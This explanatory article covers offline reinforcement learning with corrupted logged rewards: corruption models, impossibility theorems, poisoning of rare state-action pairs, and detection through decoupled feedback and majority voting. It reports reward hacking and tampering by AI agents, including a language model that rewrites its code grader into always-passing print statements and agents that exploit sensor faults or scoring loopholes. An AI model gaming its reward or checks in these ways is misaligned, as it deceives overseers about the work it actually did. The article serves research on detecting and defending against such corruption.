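# Detecting corrupted rewards in logged datasets for offline reinforcement learning

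## Logged rewards and the ways they come to be wrong

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program (the agent) learns to choose actions that maximise a numerical score (the reward). The agent usually learns by trial and error, adjusting its behaviour according to the rewards it observes. In offline reinforcement learning, it learns instead from a fixed log of past behaviour, such as hospital treatment histories or the driving record of a fleet of cars, with a reward recorded for every step. Engineers use it where experiments would be dangerous or expensive. The standard algorithms treat the recorded rewards as correct, but some may be wrong because a sensor failed, an annotator made a mistake, an attacker edited the file, or the agent that produced the log interfered with its own score. Corrupted-reward detection is the attempt to find these errors without access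 to the correct rewards.

### A robot in three rooms

The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, a transition rule and a reward. The transition rule gives the probability of each next state. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier history. For example, suppose a cleaning robot works in a house with a kitchen, a shower and a hallway that joins them. At each step the robot stays put or moves to an adjoining room, and it receives the reward of the room where it ends up: 0.9 in the kitchen, where there is cleaning to do, 0.1 in the hallway and 0 in the shower. A policy is a rule for choosing actions in each state. Later rewards count for less, because each step of delay multiplies them by a discount factor γ, which is 0.9 in this example.

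The Q-function, Q(s, a), is the expected total future reward after action a in state s. For the best policy it satisfies the Bellman equation:

Q(s, a) = r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

Here s′ is the next state, the maximum is over the actions a′ available there, and the right-hand side is an average if the outcome is random. Staying in the kitchen forever is worth 0.9 / (1 − 0.9) = 9, so moving there from the hallway is worth 0.9 + 0.9 × 9 = 9. Moving from the hallway into the shower is worth 7.38, because the robot earns nothing on arrival and its best next move is to walk back. Algorithms such as Q-learning start with arbitrary guesses and repeatedly adjust the left side of the equation towards the right side. Every Q-value therefore depends on the Q-values of the states that follow, and a false reward in one room inflates the estimated value of every route that leads there.

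Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, keep this objective but remove interaction with the environment. The algorithm must learn the best policy it can from a static set of records, each holding a state, an action, a reward and a next state. The behaviour policy that generated these records is often unknown. In their health-care example, the actions are treatments that physicians chose, and trying a partly trained policy on patients would be unacceptable.

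To improve on the physicians, the learner has to estimate what would have happened under choices that rarely appear in the log. These estimates can easily be wrong. *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Ni, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes the field's dominant response as conservatism, or pessimism, in which the algorithm lowers its value estimates for actions with little data or avoids those actions. Pessimism protects against errors from sparse data, but not against a false reward that appears ten thousand times in the log.

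An offline learner also cannot test whether a suspicious reward is correct. Suppose the log shows a reward of 1 for standing in the shower. A robot still operating in the house could go back and take more readings, which would expose a temporary glitch. More readings would not expose a constant fault, but the designers could send someone to inspect the sensor while the robot stands there. An offline learner has only the logged readings, taken under whatever conditions held at the time.

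### True reward and observed reward

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, gave the problem its standard formal shape. Their corrupt-reward decision process is an ordinary Markov decision process with one extra part. Each state s has a true reward ṙ(s), which reflects what the designers want. A corruption function C, which may differ from state to state, turns it into the observed reward:

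r̂(s) = C_s(ṙ(s))

In states where the reward is not corrupted, the corruption function C_s returns the true reward ṙ unchanged. The agent sees only the observed reward r̂, but its designers judge it by ṙ. Defining rewards on states alone loses little generality, since a larger state space can also encode the preceding action.

In one example, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then gives the maximum reading. In the model, C for the shower state maps every true reward to 1. With that reading in the three-room house, the Bellman equation gives 10 for moving from the hallway into the shower, against about 9.1 for the kitchen. The robot therefore goes to the shower and stays there, where its true reward is always zero. The learning algorithm is working correctly, but it maximizes the observed reward instead of the true one.

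Their other main example comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). In the video game CoastRunners, players are supposed to finish a boat race, but they score by hitting targets along the course. The trained agent found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets as they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and never finished the race, but scored on average 20 percent more than human players. If the true reward is finishing position or time, the observed reward agrees with it on most routes but not in the lagoon.

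The model assumes that the agent knows its current state and that a given state always distorts rewards in the same way. The 2017 paper leaves hidden states and changing corruption functions as open questions. The model also allows such a wide range of corruption functions C that, without further restrictions, no amount of data can identify the true reward. Identifying it therefore depends heavily on assumptions about where the errors came from.

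### Four causes and their traces

Random error is the mildest case. In *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, Wang, Liu and Li (2018) mention robot sensors that drift with temperature and lighting. They model the error as a table of probabilities that one reward value is recorded as another, with the same table for every state. If true rewards are 0 or 1 and each has a 10 percent chance of being flipped, recorded rewards average 0.9 in a state whose true reward is 1 and 0.1 in a state whose true reward is 0. The gap is smaller, but the better state still has the higher average. In the log, such errors are scattered across all states, and records of the same state and action show different rewards. These differences are evidence of error only if the true reward is fixed. Wang and colleagues point out that when the true reward itself varies by chance, this variation can look identical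 to recording noise.

Systematic error leaves no such disagreement. The short-circuited sensor gives 1 on every visit, so a thousand shower records all agree and are all false. Any clue has to come from elsewhere, such as similar states with different rewards or a source outside the log. The boat race is also an example of systematic error. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) reserves the word "tampering" for an agent's inappropriate influence on the process that produces its reward, and excludes gaming a badly written reward function. The boat exploited an existing difference between the scoring program and the designers' intention without changing the program, so it wasn't tampering in this sense.

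The number of records that a systematic error corrupts depends on the policy that collected the data. A scripted robot that passes the shower once a day logs only a few false rewards, but a robot trained to maximise r̂ stays there, so almost all the rewards it logs are false.

Poisoning by an outsider is different because the attacker chooses which records to corrupt. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, let an adversary read the whole dataset and replace a fixed share of it with anything. The most damaging strategy in their analysis is to concentrate all the changes on the state-action pair with the fewest records. If 10,000 records are spread evenly over 100 pairs, an attacker who may alter one percent of them can rewrite all 100 records of a single pair, leaving no accurate record of that pair for comparison. If the log is uneven, rewriting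 a rarely visited pair takes even fewer changes. One would therefore expect poisoned rewards where data are sparse and where a change would alter the learned policy, and they need not be related to what the behaviour policy was trying to achieve.

The agent that made the log can tamper with its rewards by altering either the reward function itself or the information that goes into it. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) describes an experiment with the first kind of tampering, in which a language model has write access to the program that grades its code. In training, the model learns to replace the real checks with print statements that always pass, so it scores highly whether or not its code works. The access is deliberate, to make the behaviour easy to study, and the paper does not present it as typical of production systems.

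A small standard example of the indirect route is the tomato-watering task from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), a set of miniature test environments. The agent earns reward for each tomato plant that looks watered. Stepping onto a square with a bucket makes every plant look watered, but the plants keep drying out. The designers also keep a hidden score based on the plants that really are watered. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) ran language models in a text version of the task. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini averaged an observed reward of 13.26 and a hidden score of 3.41, which they interpreted as consistent with exploiting the bucket. Qwen3-235B-Instruct, an open-weight model, scored 5.01 on both, so its log would show no net inflation of the reward, even though the same bucket was available.

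### Why tampering piles up in a few states

Tampering skews a log towards states with inflated rewards. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) models tampering as a fixed offset that each state adds to the agent's feedback. An ordinary learner maximises the sum of genuine feedback and offset, so if the offsets are large compared with the genuine differences between actions, they determine which states it visits. When the agent stumbles on an inflated state, its estimate for that state rises, it returns more often, and each return yields another inflated reading. Nothing corrects the estimate, because a standard agent receives feedback only on the action it has just taken. If that action tampers with the feedback, neither the agent nor anyone who later uses the log gets an accurate reading of it.

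In a 2017 paper, Everitt and colleagues tested a Q-learning agent on a grid of 25 tiles. One tile was corrupt, with an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. A goal tile had a true reward of 0.9, and empty tiles gave 0.1. After a million steps, averaged over 100 runs, the agent had a mean observed reward of 0.923 and a mean true reward of 0.0085. Each step on the corrupt tile adds one unit of false reward, so the difference between the two averages means the agent spent about 91 percent of its time there. Adding more goal tiles made almost no difference. The corrupt tile stands for any source of false reward, so a sensor fault would fill the log with false rewards in the same way once a reward-maximising agent had found it.

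Many maximal rewards in one state are a reason to inspect that state, but they are weak evidence of corruption by themselves. Without the corrupt tile, the best policy would have been to stay on the goal tile, and the log would have looked much the same, with rewards of 0.9 instead of 1. The pattern of behaviour sometimes helps. In the gridworld version of the boat race, GPT-5-mini only moved back and forth between two squares after step 36, while Qwen3-235B-Thinking kept going round the track. But one has to know that the task is a race to tell which run failed.

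### Counting the damage

One of the two ways researchers measure corruption is by the contamination rate ε, the fraction of records altered, whatever the size of the change. Zhang and colleagues brought this measure into offline reinforcement learning from robust statistics, and *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) still uses it, with ε restricted to less than one half.

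*Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2023) adds up the size of the alterations instead. Its cumulative corruption ζ sums, over all steps of all episodes, the amount by which corruption shifts the right-hand side of the Bellman equation. When only rewards are wrong, that amount is the absolute difference between r̂ and ṙ. Logs with the same ζ can have very different ε. In a log of 10,000 records, moving 100 rewards by a full unit gives ζ = 100 and ε = 0.01, while moving every reward by a hundredth of a unit gives ζ = 100 and ε = 1. The paper relates the two measures by ε = ζ/nH for n episodes of H steps, which gives 0.01 in both cases and so is far too low for the second.

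Neither number measures how many states are affected, which matters a good deal for tampering. In the 25-tile grid, only four percent of the states were corrupt, but a log of the Q-learning agent's run would have an ε of about 0.91. Guarantees that require most records to be uncorrupted would not cover that log.

### Detection, robustness and repair

Someone who suspects that a log contains corrupted rewards may want detection, robustness or repair. Detection means deciding, record by record, which rewards are corrupted. It is judged by the share of corrupted records found and the number of uncorrupted records wrongly flagged. Robustness means learning a policy that earns a high true reward despite the corruption. Repair means replacing observed rewards with better estimates of the true ones.

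An algorithm can be robust to corrupted data without detecting the corruption. The algorithms of Zhang and colleagues and of Ye and colleagues aim only at robustness. Ye and colleagues assume that the learner knows the total amount of corruption but not which data points it affects, and their method does not need to identify those points.

Corrupted rewards can also be corrected without detecting which records are wrong. If the flipping probabilities are known, Wang and colleagues replace each observed reward with a surrogate value, chosen so that its average equals the true reward. With rewards of 0 and 1 and a 10 percent flip rate in each direction, every observed 1 becomes 1.125 and every observed 0 becomes −0.125. Every individual record is now wrong, but a state whose true reward is 1 still averages 0.9 × 1.125 − 0.1 × 0.125 = 1. The correction adds variance, which grows without limit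 as the sum of the two flip rates approaches 100 percent. The method also assumes that the flip probabilities are the same in every state, so it cannot correct a shower that always reads 1.

Detecting corrupted rewards does not settle what to do about them. Deleting the flagged shower records removes the false reward along with everything else the log contained about the shower, and whether the learner then stays away depends on how it treats states without data. A detector may also miss some corruption. Uesato and colleagues warn that human evaluators will typically find it hard to spot every form of tampering, so a policy may come upon one they miss. Robustness to corrupted rewards may be enough for an engineer who only needs a safe policy, but not for an investigator who wants to know whether an agent tampered with its reward, because learning a good policy from the log does not answer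 that question.

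## Why the data alone cannot settle which rewards are true

If two different sets of true rewards, each with its own pattern of corruption, would produce exactly the same log, no calculation on the log can tell them apart, and more records of the same kind do not help. In statistical terms, the true reward is not identifiable. The main negative results in this field all construct such a pair, but they differ in how much corruption they require. One allows the sensor to fail in any way, while another requires only half a percent of the records to be false.

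### The mirror-image house

The most general result is a "no free lunch" theorem by Everitt and colleagues. They measure performance by regret, the amount of true reward a policy gives up compared with the best policy for that environment. Take any environment with true rewards ṙ(s) between 0 and 1 and a corruption function C. Its mirror image has these true rewards and this corruption function:

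ṙ⁻(s) = 1 − ṙ(s)

C⁻_s(x) = C_s(1 − x)

The mirrored corruption function turns the reward back to its original value and then applies the original corruption. The observed reward is therefore C_s(1 − (1 − ṙ(s))) = C_s(ṙ(s)), exactly as before. In the three-room house from the previous section, where the shower short-circuits the sensor, the two explanations look like this:

| Room | Observed reward | True reward in the original house | True reward in the mirror house |
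|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 (corrupted) |
| Hallway | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 (corrupted) |
| Shower | 1 | 0 (corrupted) | 1 |

A detector that labels every record correctly in the original house labels every record wrongly in the mirror house.

A learner has the same problem. Whatever it does, its true rewards in the two houses add up to exactly 1 per step. Staying in the kitchen earns 0.9 in the original house, which is the best possible there, but 0.1 in the mirror house, where staying in the shower earns 1. The learner's regret per step is therefore 0 in the original and 0.9 in the mirror. Staying in the shower reverses these regrets. Because the readings are the same, the learner has to behave the same way in both houses, so lowering its regret in one raises it by the same amount in the other. The best it can do is choose between kitchen and shower by tossing a coin, which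 gives a regret of about 0.45 per step in each house.

The general proof applies this argument to the environment with the widest gap between its best and worst policies. It shows that every policy's worst-case regret is at least half the highest regret any policy could have. Everitt and colleagues proved this for an agent acting in its environment, but the argument also holds for a fixed log if whoever produced the log responded only to observed rewards. In that case, any given log is equally likely in both houses. The argument does not cover a log made by a person who knew the true rewards, because that person's choices are evidence about which rooms are worth visiting.

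Everitt and colleagues do not find their theorem surprising, because if every corruption function is possible, the observed reward has no connection to the true one. The mirror house is also far-fetched, since its sensor would have to give almost inverted readings in two rooms and correct readings in the room with running water. Any engineer would dismiss it, but they would be relying on knowledge of sensors that is not in the log.

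### Two corrupt states are enough

The natural next step is to assume that corruption is limited, and Everitt and colleagues do this by capping the number of corrupt states. The designers vouch for some states as safe, and at most q of the remaining, risky states are corrupt. Everitt and colleagues do not assume that every observed reward is close to the true one, because their own examples violate this. In the shower, the observed reward is the highest possible but the true reward is zero. They also assume an easy environment. The agent can reach every state and stay in any of them, and good rewards are plentiful: at least half of the risky states have a true reward of 0.5 or more, at least 90 percent have 0.1 or more, and so on along the scale.

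Even here, a careful Bayesian learner can fail almost completely. It starts with a probability for every environment that the assumptions allow, updates these probabilities as it observes rewards, and then maximises the expected true reward. Unlike Q-learning, it uses a high reading only as evidence and will avoid a state whose reading it infers is false.

Suppose there are ten risky states with observed rewards of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.0, and at most two of them are corrupt. After seeing all ten, the learner settles on the state that looks best given its prior beliefs, say the one with an observed reward of 1.0. But the observations fit equally well if that state's true reward is 0.1 and the state observed at 0.1 has a true reward of 1.0. This case satisfies every assumption, since only two states are corrupt and the true rewards still run from 0.1 to 1.0. The learner then earns 0.1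 per step forever when it could earn 1.0, so its regret is 0.9 per step. With n risky states, the regret per step is 1 − 1/n, or 0.99 for a hundred states. A different prior doesn't solve the problem, because a similar change to two states' true rewards works against whichever state the learner prefers.

This argument fails if at most one state can be corrupt. If the state reading 1.0 had a true reward of 0.1 and every other reading were correct, two of the ten states would have a true reward of 0.1, and the assumption of plentiful reward permits only one. The learner could therefore trust the highest reading and find the best state. If two states can be corrupt, it may end up in the worst state instead, and no amount of logged data reveals which limit applies.

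This is a worst-case result and does not imply that Bayesian learners usually fail. A Bayesian learner does as well as any learner can when performance is averaged over its own prior. If the prior accurately describes how sensors break, the learner will mostly choose well. But the readings cannot correct a prior that is wrong about which states are corrupt.

### One log, two explanations

In these examples every reading from a corrupt state may be false. Zhang and colleagues show that limiting the share of false records, called the contamination rate ε, does not solve the problem. They use the simplest kind of decision problem, a two-armed bandit, which has one state and two actions, called arms. Pulling an arm gives a random reward of 0 or 1.

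Suppose a log holds 10,000 pulls of two arms. Arm 1 has 1,000 records, and 750 of them have a reward of 1, so its observed mean is 0.75. Arm 2 has 9,000 records and an observed mean of 0.50. An attacker may have altered 5 percent of the log, or 500 records.

One explanation is that nobody changed the log and arm 1's true mean reward is 0.75. The other is that its true mean is only 0.25, and its 1,000 pulls gave 250 ones and 750 zeros before the attacker changed 500 of the zeros to ones. Both explanations lead to the same file. In general, if p is the share of records on arm 1, its observed mean is 1/2 + ε/(2p), while its true mean after an attack may be as low as 1/2 − ε/(2p).

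A learner that approaches the best policy as clean logs grow must pick arm 1, because the log may be clean. If the log is poisoned, the learner then loses 0.25 on every pull. A learner that instead picks arm 2 in case the log is poisoned loses 0.25 on every pull if the log is clean, and a longer log does not reduce that loss. Zhang and colleagues' theorem widens the gap by setting arm 1's share equal to ε. With only 500 records on arm 1, the attacker can rewrite all of them, so an arm that never gives a reward looks like one that always does, and the learner loses 0.5 per pull. Their guarantee holds with a probability of at least one quarter. It is not certain because the number of records on arm 1, and so the number the attacker has to change, varies by chance and sometimes exceeds the budget.

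Being told the attacker's budget would not help the learner. In this theorem, the learner may be told that an attacker, if there was one, changed 5 percent of the records, but it is not told whether there was one. If it were told that the log was poisoned, it could calculate that arm 1 may be worth as little as 0.25 and arm 2 at least 0.44, and a pessimistic learner would choose arm 2. Arm 2 could still be the wrong choice, but choosing it protects the learner from doing much worse than the option with plenty of records, which is about as much as offline methods guarantee. Without full coverage, then, no method does well on both clean and corrupted logs unless it is told which kind it has.

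"Full coverage" here means that every action makes up at least some minimum share of the log, and that minimum must be well above ε to be useful. If each arm had 5,000 records, 500 changes could alter the difference between the two means by at most 0.1, so arm 1, which leads by 0.25, would stay ahead. The learner could then choose arm 1 without knowing whether an attack had occurred. Zhang and colleagues' algorithm likewise does not need to know ε when coverage is full.

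In practice, someone usually has to guess how much corruption a dataset contains. In their 2023 paper, Ye and colleagues derive a setting in theory from a known amount of corruption, but they tune it in their experiments. Tuning requires a way to tell which value works better, and a log with doubtful rewards does not provide one.

Finding the individual false records in the bandit example is harder still. Suppose the attacker confessed to creating 500 of arm 1's 750 zeros by altering the recorded rewards. All 750 records would still look identical, so an investigator who flagged them all would raise 250 false alarms. To separate the altered records from the genuine records, the investigator would need some further detail that differs between them, such as a time stamp.

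### How half a percent of the log can shift a mean by half

The bandit example depends on one arm having few records. Larger problems can't avoid this, because some state-action pair always has the fewest records. Zhang and colleagues turn this into a second theorem about the loss that remains even when the learning algorithm is designed to account for an attack. They use a linear model, in which d numerical features describe each state-action pair and the expected reward is a weighted sum of those features. A table of S states and A actions is a special case with d = S × A.

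If ε is 0.5 percent in the same log of 10,000 records over 100 state-action pairs, the attacker can change 50 rewards. However the records are spread, at least one pair has no more than 100 of them, because the average is 100. If the rarest pair has exactly 100 records and its true reward is 0, changing 50 of its zeros to ones raises its observed mean to 0.5. This shift equals the number of pairs times ε, here 100 × 0.005.

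Now suppose another pair has a reward of 0.25, both in the log and in truth. The rare pair's true reward is 0.5 if its records are genuine and 0 if they are false. A learner that always chooses the rare pair loses 0.25 per step if the records are false, and one that always chooses the other pair loses 0.25 per step if they are genuine. Choosing between the pairs with equal probability loses 0.125 per step in either case.

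The loss recurs at every step if the agent can keep taking the same action. Zhang and colleagues arrange their states as a branching tree in which the agent needs at most about half of an episode to reach the end of a branch, where it stays and collects the same reward until the episode is over. The total loss therefore grows with the episode length H, and the theorem gives an unavoidable loss of order

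d × H × ε

for any algorithm and any way of distributing the records. An infinitely long log would not reduce it. Even a learner that could plan the data collection itself, without knowing the rewards in advance, could not avoid having a rarest pair, and an even spread is the best case.

In the formal proof, the attacker lowers rewards instead of raising them. The rare pair has a true mean reward of about 0.5, and the attacker changes all of its ones to zeros. The log then contains a hundred zeros for an action that the behaviour policy seldom took, so a search for suspiciously high rewards would miss the corrupted pair. The attacker does not need to inspect the finished log, only to know how often the behaviour policy tends to try each action.

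Results in robust statistics are usually more encouraging. Contaminating 0.5 percent of a set of rewards between 0 and 1 can shift their average by at most 0.005. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to the fact that a reinforcement learner has to estimate many averages from one mixed pool of data. The attacker can use the entire budget on one of them, which in the example raises that average's contamination rate from 0.5 percent to 50 percent. With 200 pairs, the same budget would cover every record of the rarest pair, and the lower bound would span the whole range of rewards.

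Measuring corruption by its size gives the same result. Ye and colleagues adapted this construction to their cumulative corruption ζ and found an unavoidable loss of order dζ/n for n episodes. With 50 changes of a full unit in 10,000 one-step episodes and d = 100, dζ/n is again 0.5. The factor d reflects the log's coverage, and worse coverage gives a larger loss. *Towards Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Against Adversarial Corruption* (Ye, He and colleagues, 2024) studies an attacker who alters transitions while the rewards are known. Its lower bound for offline learning is proportional to the corruption per trajectory divided by a coverage coefficient. In a linear problem that coefficient is of order 1/d, so dividing by it gives the factor d.

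### What an online learner escapes

A learner that can still act can resolve the bandit puzzle by pulling arm 1 more often. Suppose it makes 10,000 new pulls, 5,000 on each arm, and the attacker again alters 5 percent of the results. Those 500 changes can shift arm 1's mean by at most 0.1. Apart from chance variation, an arm that pays 0.25 will average no more than 0.35, and one that pays 0.75 will average no less than 0.65, so the learner can tell the two explanations apart. Zhang and colleagues concluded that learning from corrupted data is strictly harder offline than online. They also noted that the best lower bound then known for online learning was of order Hε, without the factor d.

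Later work has made that contrast less sharp. The number of actions matters online too if the attacker sees an action before deciding whether to corrupt its reward. *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (2024) proves that with K arms and a total corruption budget of ζ, such an attacker can force any online algorithm into a total regret of order Kζ. Roughly, the attacker can disguise a good arm for about ζ pulls, so the learner cannot safely abandon any of the K arms much sooner. Over T rounds, the average regret per round is of order K × ζ/T, which has the same form as the offline bound of d × ε. The 2024 paper by Ye and colleagues has a matching result for longer tasks with corrupted transitions, a total regret of order Hdζ.

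*Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (Di and Gu, 2026) describes an attack that also resembles the one on the rarest pair. The attacker corrupts the reward only when the learner tries a rarely used action. Many online algorithms give such observations extra weight to make up for their rarity. If the learner takes an action once in a hundred rounds, each reward observed for it is multiplied by a hundred, and so is any corruption in that reward. Di and Gu's algorithm avoids this amplification, but its regret still contains a term of order dζ, which earlier work had shown to be unavoidable.

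The learner does better if the attacker must commit before seeing its action. Liu, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2024) proved in *Corruption-Robust Linear Bandits* that the factor multiplying the corruption then falls from d to the square root of d, or from 100 to 10 when d = 100. (They count the largest corruption the attacker prepared for any action in each round, whether or not the learner took that action.) Only a learner that randomises gets this benefit. If its choices are predictable, the attacker can target the action in advance, and the factor returns to d. Someone who edits a finished log can already see every action and doesn't have to guess.

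Not knowing the amount of corruption is also a bigger problem when the attacker sees the action. *A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Dann and Zimmert, 2021) describes a method that runs several copies of a robust algorithm side by side, each with a different guess about the total corruption ζ. Against an attacker who commits first, this gives a regret of order √T + ζ without knowing ζ, leaving out factors for the number of states and actions. When the attacker sees the action, according to *Stochastic Linear Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (2020), the average regret of any algorithm that is close to optimal on clean data can shrink towards zero only if the corruption grows more slowly than √T. Over a million rounds, √T is 1,000, or 0.1% of the data. This limit is similar to the two-armed bandit theorem, but it is milder and applies to online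 learning.

An online learner reliably gains control over coverage. In the comparison by Ye, He and their co-authors, the online loss depends on the complexity of the problem, because the agent can explore, while the offline loss depends on the quality of the existing dataset. The two losses can be about equal when the log covers everything evenly, but they differ greatly when the crucial action appears ten times.

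However, exploration does not fix a constant fault. In both the mirror-image house and the ten-state example, agents fail even though they can explore for as long as they like.

### What the theorems leave open

These results all concern the worst case, and a given log may be far from it. In the two-armed bandit, no permitted attack can have reversed the order of the arms if the apparently better arm leads by more than ε divided by the smaller arm's share of the records. When every pair has 100 records, altering a single record among 10,000 has little effect, since it shifts one mean by at most 0.01. The learner can then find a good policy even though nobody can tell which record is false.

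Assumptions about the rewards can also rule out one of the competing explanations. The attacker in the 1,000-record example could hide because arm 1's rewards are random, so a mixture of ones and zeros is normal. If each arm always gave the same reward, the mixture would expose the attack. But this assumption doesn't help when the attacker can rewrite every record of an action, as in the version with 500 records on arm 1.

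Another useful assumption is that only a few features matter. In *Sparse Offline Reinforcement Learning with Corruption Robustness*, Tran, Nika and colleagues (2025) consider problems where only s of the d features, unknown to the learner, affect rewards and transitions. Their bound on the loss grows with the square root of s rather than the square root of d, as in earlier bounds. With 10 relevant features out of 1,000, this makes the bound ten times smaller. The result does not contradict Zhang and colleagues' lower bound, which relies on a construction in which every dimension matters. The method still requires a log that covers a good policy, and the estimator with the best guarantee is too slow to compute in general. A faster estimator exists, but corruption affects it more.

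A learner can also limit the damage without identifying any false reward. Everitt and colleagues analyse quantilisation, in which an agent picks at random among all states whose observed reward exceeds a threshold. In the ten-state example, their formula puts the threshold at about 0.55, which leaves the five states with observed rewards of 0.6 to 1.0. If the top state is really worth 0.1, the random choice earns 0.62 on average, whereas the Bayesian learner earned 0.1. If all the observed rewards are correct, the random choice averages only 0.8, although a state worth 1.0 is available. If at most 0.1 percent of states are corrupt, regret is guaranteed to be no more than about 0.06 per step. This guarantee depends on high rewards being common and on the agent being able to stay in whichever state it chooses. Everitt and colleagues define a version for other environments but consider it unsuitable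 for practical use.

The lower bound of order dHε applies to finding the best policy. Zhang and colleagues left open whether easier tasks, such as estimating the value of a given policy or imitating the logged behaviour, have the same dependence on d. For example, a hospital that only wants to know how well its current treatment rule performs does not need an accurate reward for every treatment its physicians rarely tried.

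None of the theorems covers a log that contains other evidence of the true reward. The ten-state trap works because the only evidence about a state is the reading taken in that state. If the log also held assessments of that state made from other states, and most of them were accurate, the learner could identify its true reward by majority vote.

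## Extra evidence that makes corruption detectable

A second source of evidence about the true reward can reveal false readings in a log if it does not fail in the same places as the logged rewards. This evidence may be a report on the same state from elsewhere, repeated readings with a stable error rate, an expert's behaviour, or a few records that someone has checked.

### Reports from other states

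Everitt and colleagues propose decoupled feedback, which lets an agent receive reward readings for a state while it is in a different one. With ordinary feedback, an agent in state s receives a reading only for s. With decoupled feedback, it receives a reading for a randomly chosen state s′, which is blank if s′ cannot be assessed from s. A corrupt state may give false readings for any state, but all other states give only true readings or blanks. As before, at most q states are corrupt.

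Their smallest example has two states, rewards of 0 or 1, and at most one corrupt state:

| Feedback | Readings taken in state 1 | Readings taken in state 2 | True rewards that fit (state 1, state 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | State 1: 0 | State 2: 1 | (0, 0), (0, 1) or (1, 1) |
| Decoupled | State 1: 0, state 2: 1 | State 1: 0, state 2: 1 | (0, 1) |

Ordinary feedback rules out only (1, 0), because it would make both readings false. Decoupled feedback rules out every answer except (0, 1), because any other would make both states corrupt.

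Two reporting states are enough here only because they agree. If they disagreed about state 1, one of them would be corrupt, but it would take a third to tell which. The general theorem therefore has a stronger condition. A state's true reward is recoverable if at least one state known to be safe reports on it, or if more than 2q states do. In the second case at most q reports are false, so a majority vote gives the true reward.

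Suppose each room of the three-room house reports on all three rooms, and at most one room is corrupt. The kitchen and hallway both report 0.9 for the kitchen, 0.1 for the hallway and 0 for the shower. The short-circuited sensor in the shower reports 1 for all three. A majority vote gives the shower a reward of 0, so every logged shower reward of 1 is false. The mirror-image house is ruled out because it would make all three rooms corrupt. Everitt and colleagues add that the agent can sometimes need fewer reports, because it can exclude states it has found to be corrupt.

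The theorem assumes an agent that explores at random until it has seen every necessary combination of reporting state and reported state. In the offline setting, the log must already contain those combinations. If the robot that made the log settled in the shower, the log may contain thousands of reports on the kitchen, nearly all of them made from the shower.

Few logs contain readings of this kind, but duplicate sensors or several annotators can serve the same purpose. These sensors or annotators then replace states as the reporters, and q is the number of them that may be wrong about a given record. Engineers can also recompute rewards from stored states. In the experiment where a language model overwrote the program that graded its code, engineers could rerun the saved code against an untouched copy of the tests. Recomputing would not help in the tomato-watering task if the log stored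 only what the agent saw, because a program that scores those observations would repeat the error.

Majority voting doesn't correct errors that the reporters share. If three annotators each misjudge 10 percent of records independently, the majority is wrong on 2.8 percent. If they misjudge the same 10 percent because they all follow the same mistaken instruction, the majority is wrong on 10 percent and the annotators agree on every record. Everitt and colleagues note that their no-free-lunch theorem also applies to decoupled feedback, so without a limit on corruption, a log with no corrupt states can look the same as one in which every state is corrupt in a consistent way.

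### Asking about one action while taking another

Uesato and colleagues use decoupling to cancel corruption without identifying it. At each step, their agent takes one action and asks a supervisor to rate another, sampled independently from the same policy. The rating covers the action's long-term consequences. Suppose honest work should be rated 0.6 and tampering 0.2, but tampering adds 5 to the next rating. An ordinary agent receives 5.2 for tampering and 0.6 for work. If the decoupled agent tampers half the time, both ratings rise by 2.5 on average, to 2.7 for tampering and 3.1 for work, which preserves the correct difference of 0.4.

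They tested this in a simulated 3D world where the agent collects apples and can push the blocks that store its feedback. A standard agent tampered in 78 percent of episodes. The best decoupled agent tampered in 6 percent, the same rate as an agent trained on true rewards that it could not alter. Decoupling explained only part of the drop, since a similar agent rated on the actions it took tampered in 18 percent.

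The error cancels only if tampering shifts all ratings in a state equally. If the agent could raise only the ratings for tampering, decoupling would not remove the error. Engineers would also have to collect the separate ratings when they make the log, because an ordinary log has none.

### Random errors with stable rates

Repeated readings from one source can reveal errors that are random and have fixed probabilities. Wang and colleagues call their table of error probabilities a confusion matrix. Their correction needs this matrix, but an engineer rarely has it. They therefore estimate it in two steps, assuming that the true reward for each state-action pair never varies:

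1. For each state-action pair, take the most common observed reward as the true one.
2. Across all pairs with the same estimated true reward, count how often each reward was observed.

Suppose one action has 88 reward readings of 1 and 12 of 0, and another has 9 readings of 1 and 91 of 0. The majority votes are 1 and 0, so the estimated error rates are 12 percent for true ones and 9 percent for true zeros. The vote is also a simple way to detect false readings, because any reading that differs from a correct vote must be false.

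In their experiments, the agents learned by interacting with an environment, not from a log. One task was CartPole, in which the agent balances a pole on a cart and can score at most 200. With 30 percent of rewards flipped, Q-learning scored 134.9 without correction and 161.1 with the estimated matrix. At 70 percent, the scores were 56.6 and 172.1. A majority vote cannot explain that improvement by itself, because most readings are false at that rate and the vote should pick the wrong reward.

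Results on Atari games were less consistent. At a 30 percent noise rate, correction with an estimated matrix raised scores by an average of 80.8 percent over five games. In Seaquest, however, it lowered the score from 408.7 to 262.4, while correction with the true matrix raised it to 727.8. The states in these games are images that rarely repeat, so Wang and colleagues treated each batch of 32 adjacent frames as one state. A log of images would need similar grouping, because voting requires more than one record of the same state-action pair.

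More noise also requires more data. In their analysis of Q-learning with a known matrix, the upper bound on the number of samples grows with the inverse square of the matrix's determinant. For rewards of 0 and 1 with equal flip rates, the bound is about 1.6 times its noise-free value at 10 percent noise, 6 times at 30 percent and 100 times at 45 percent.

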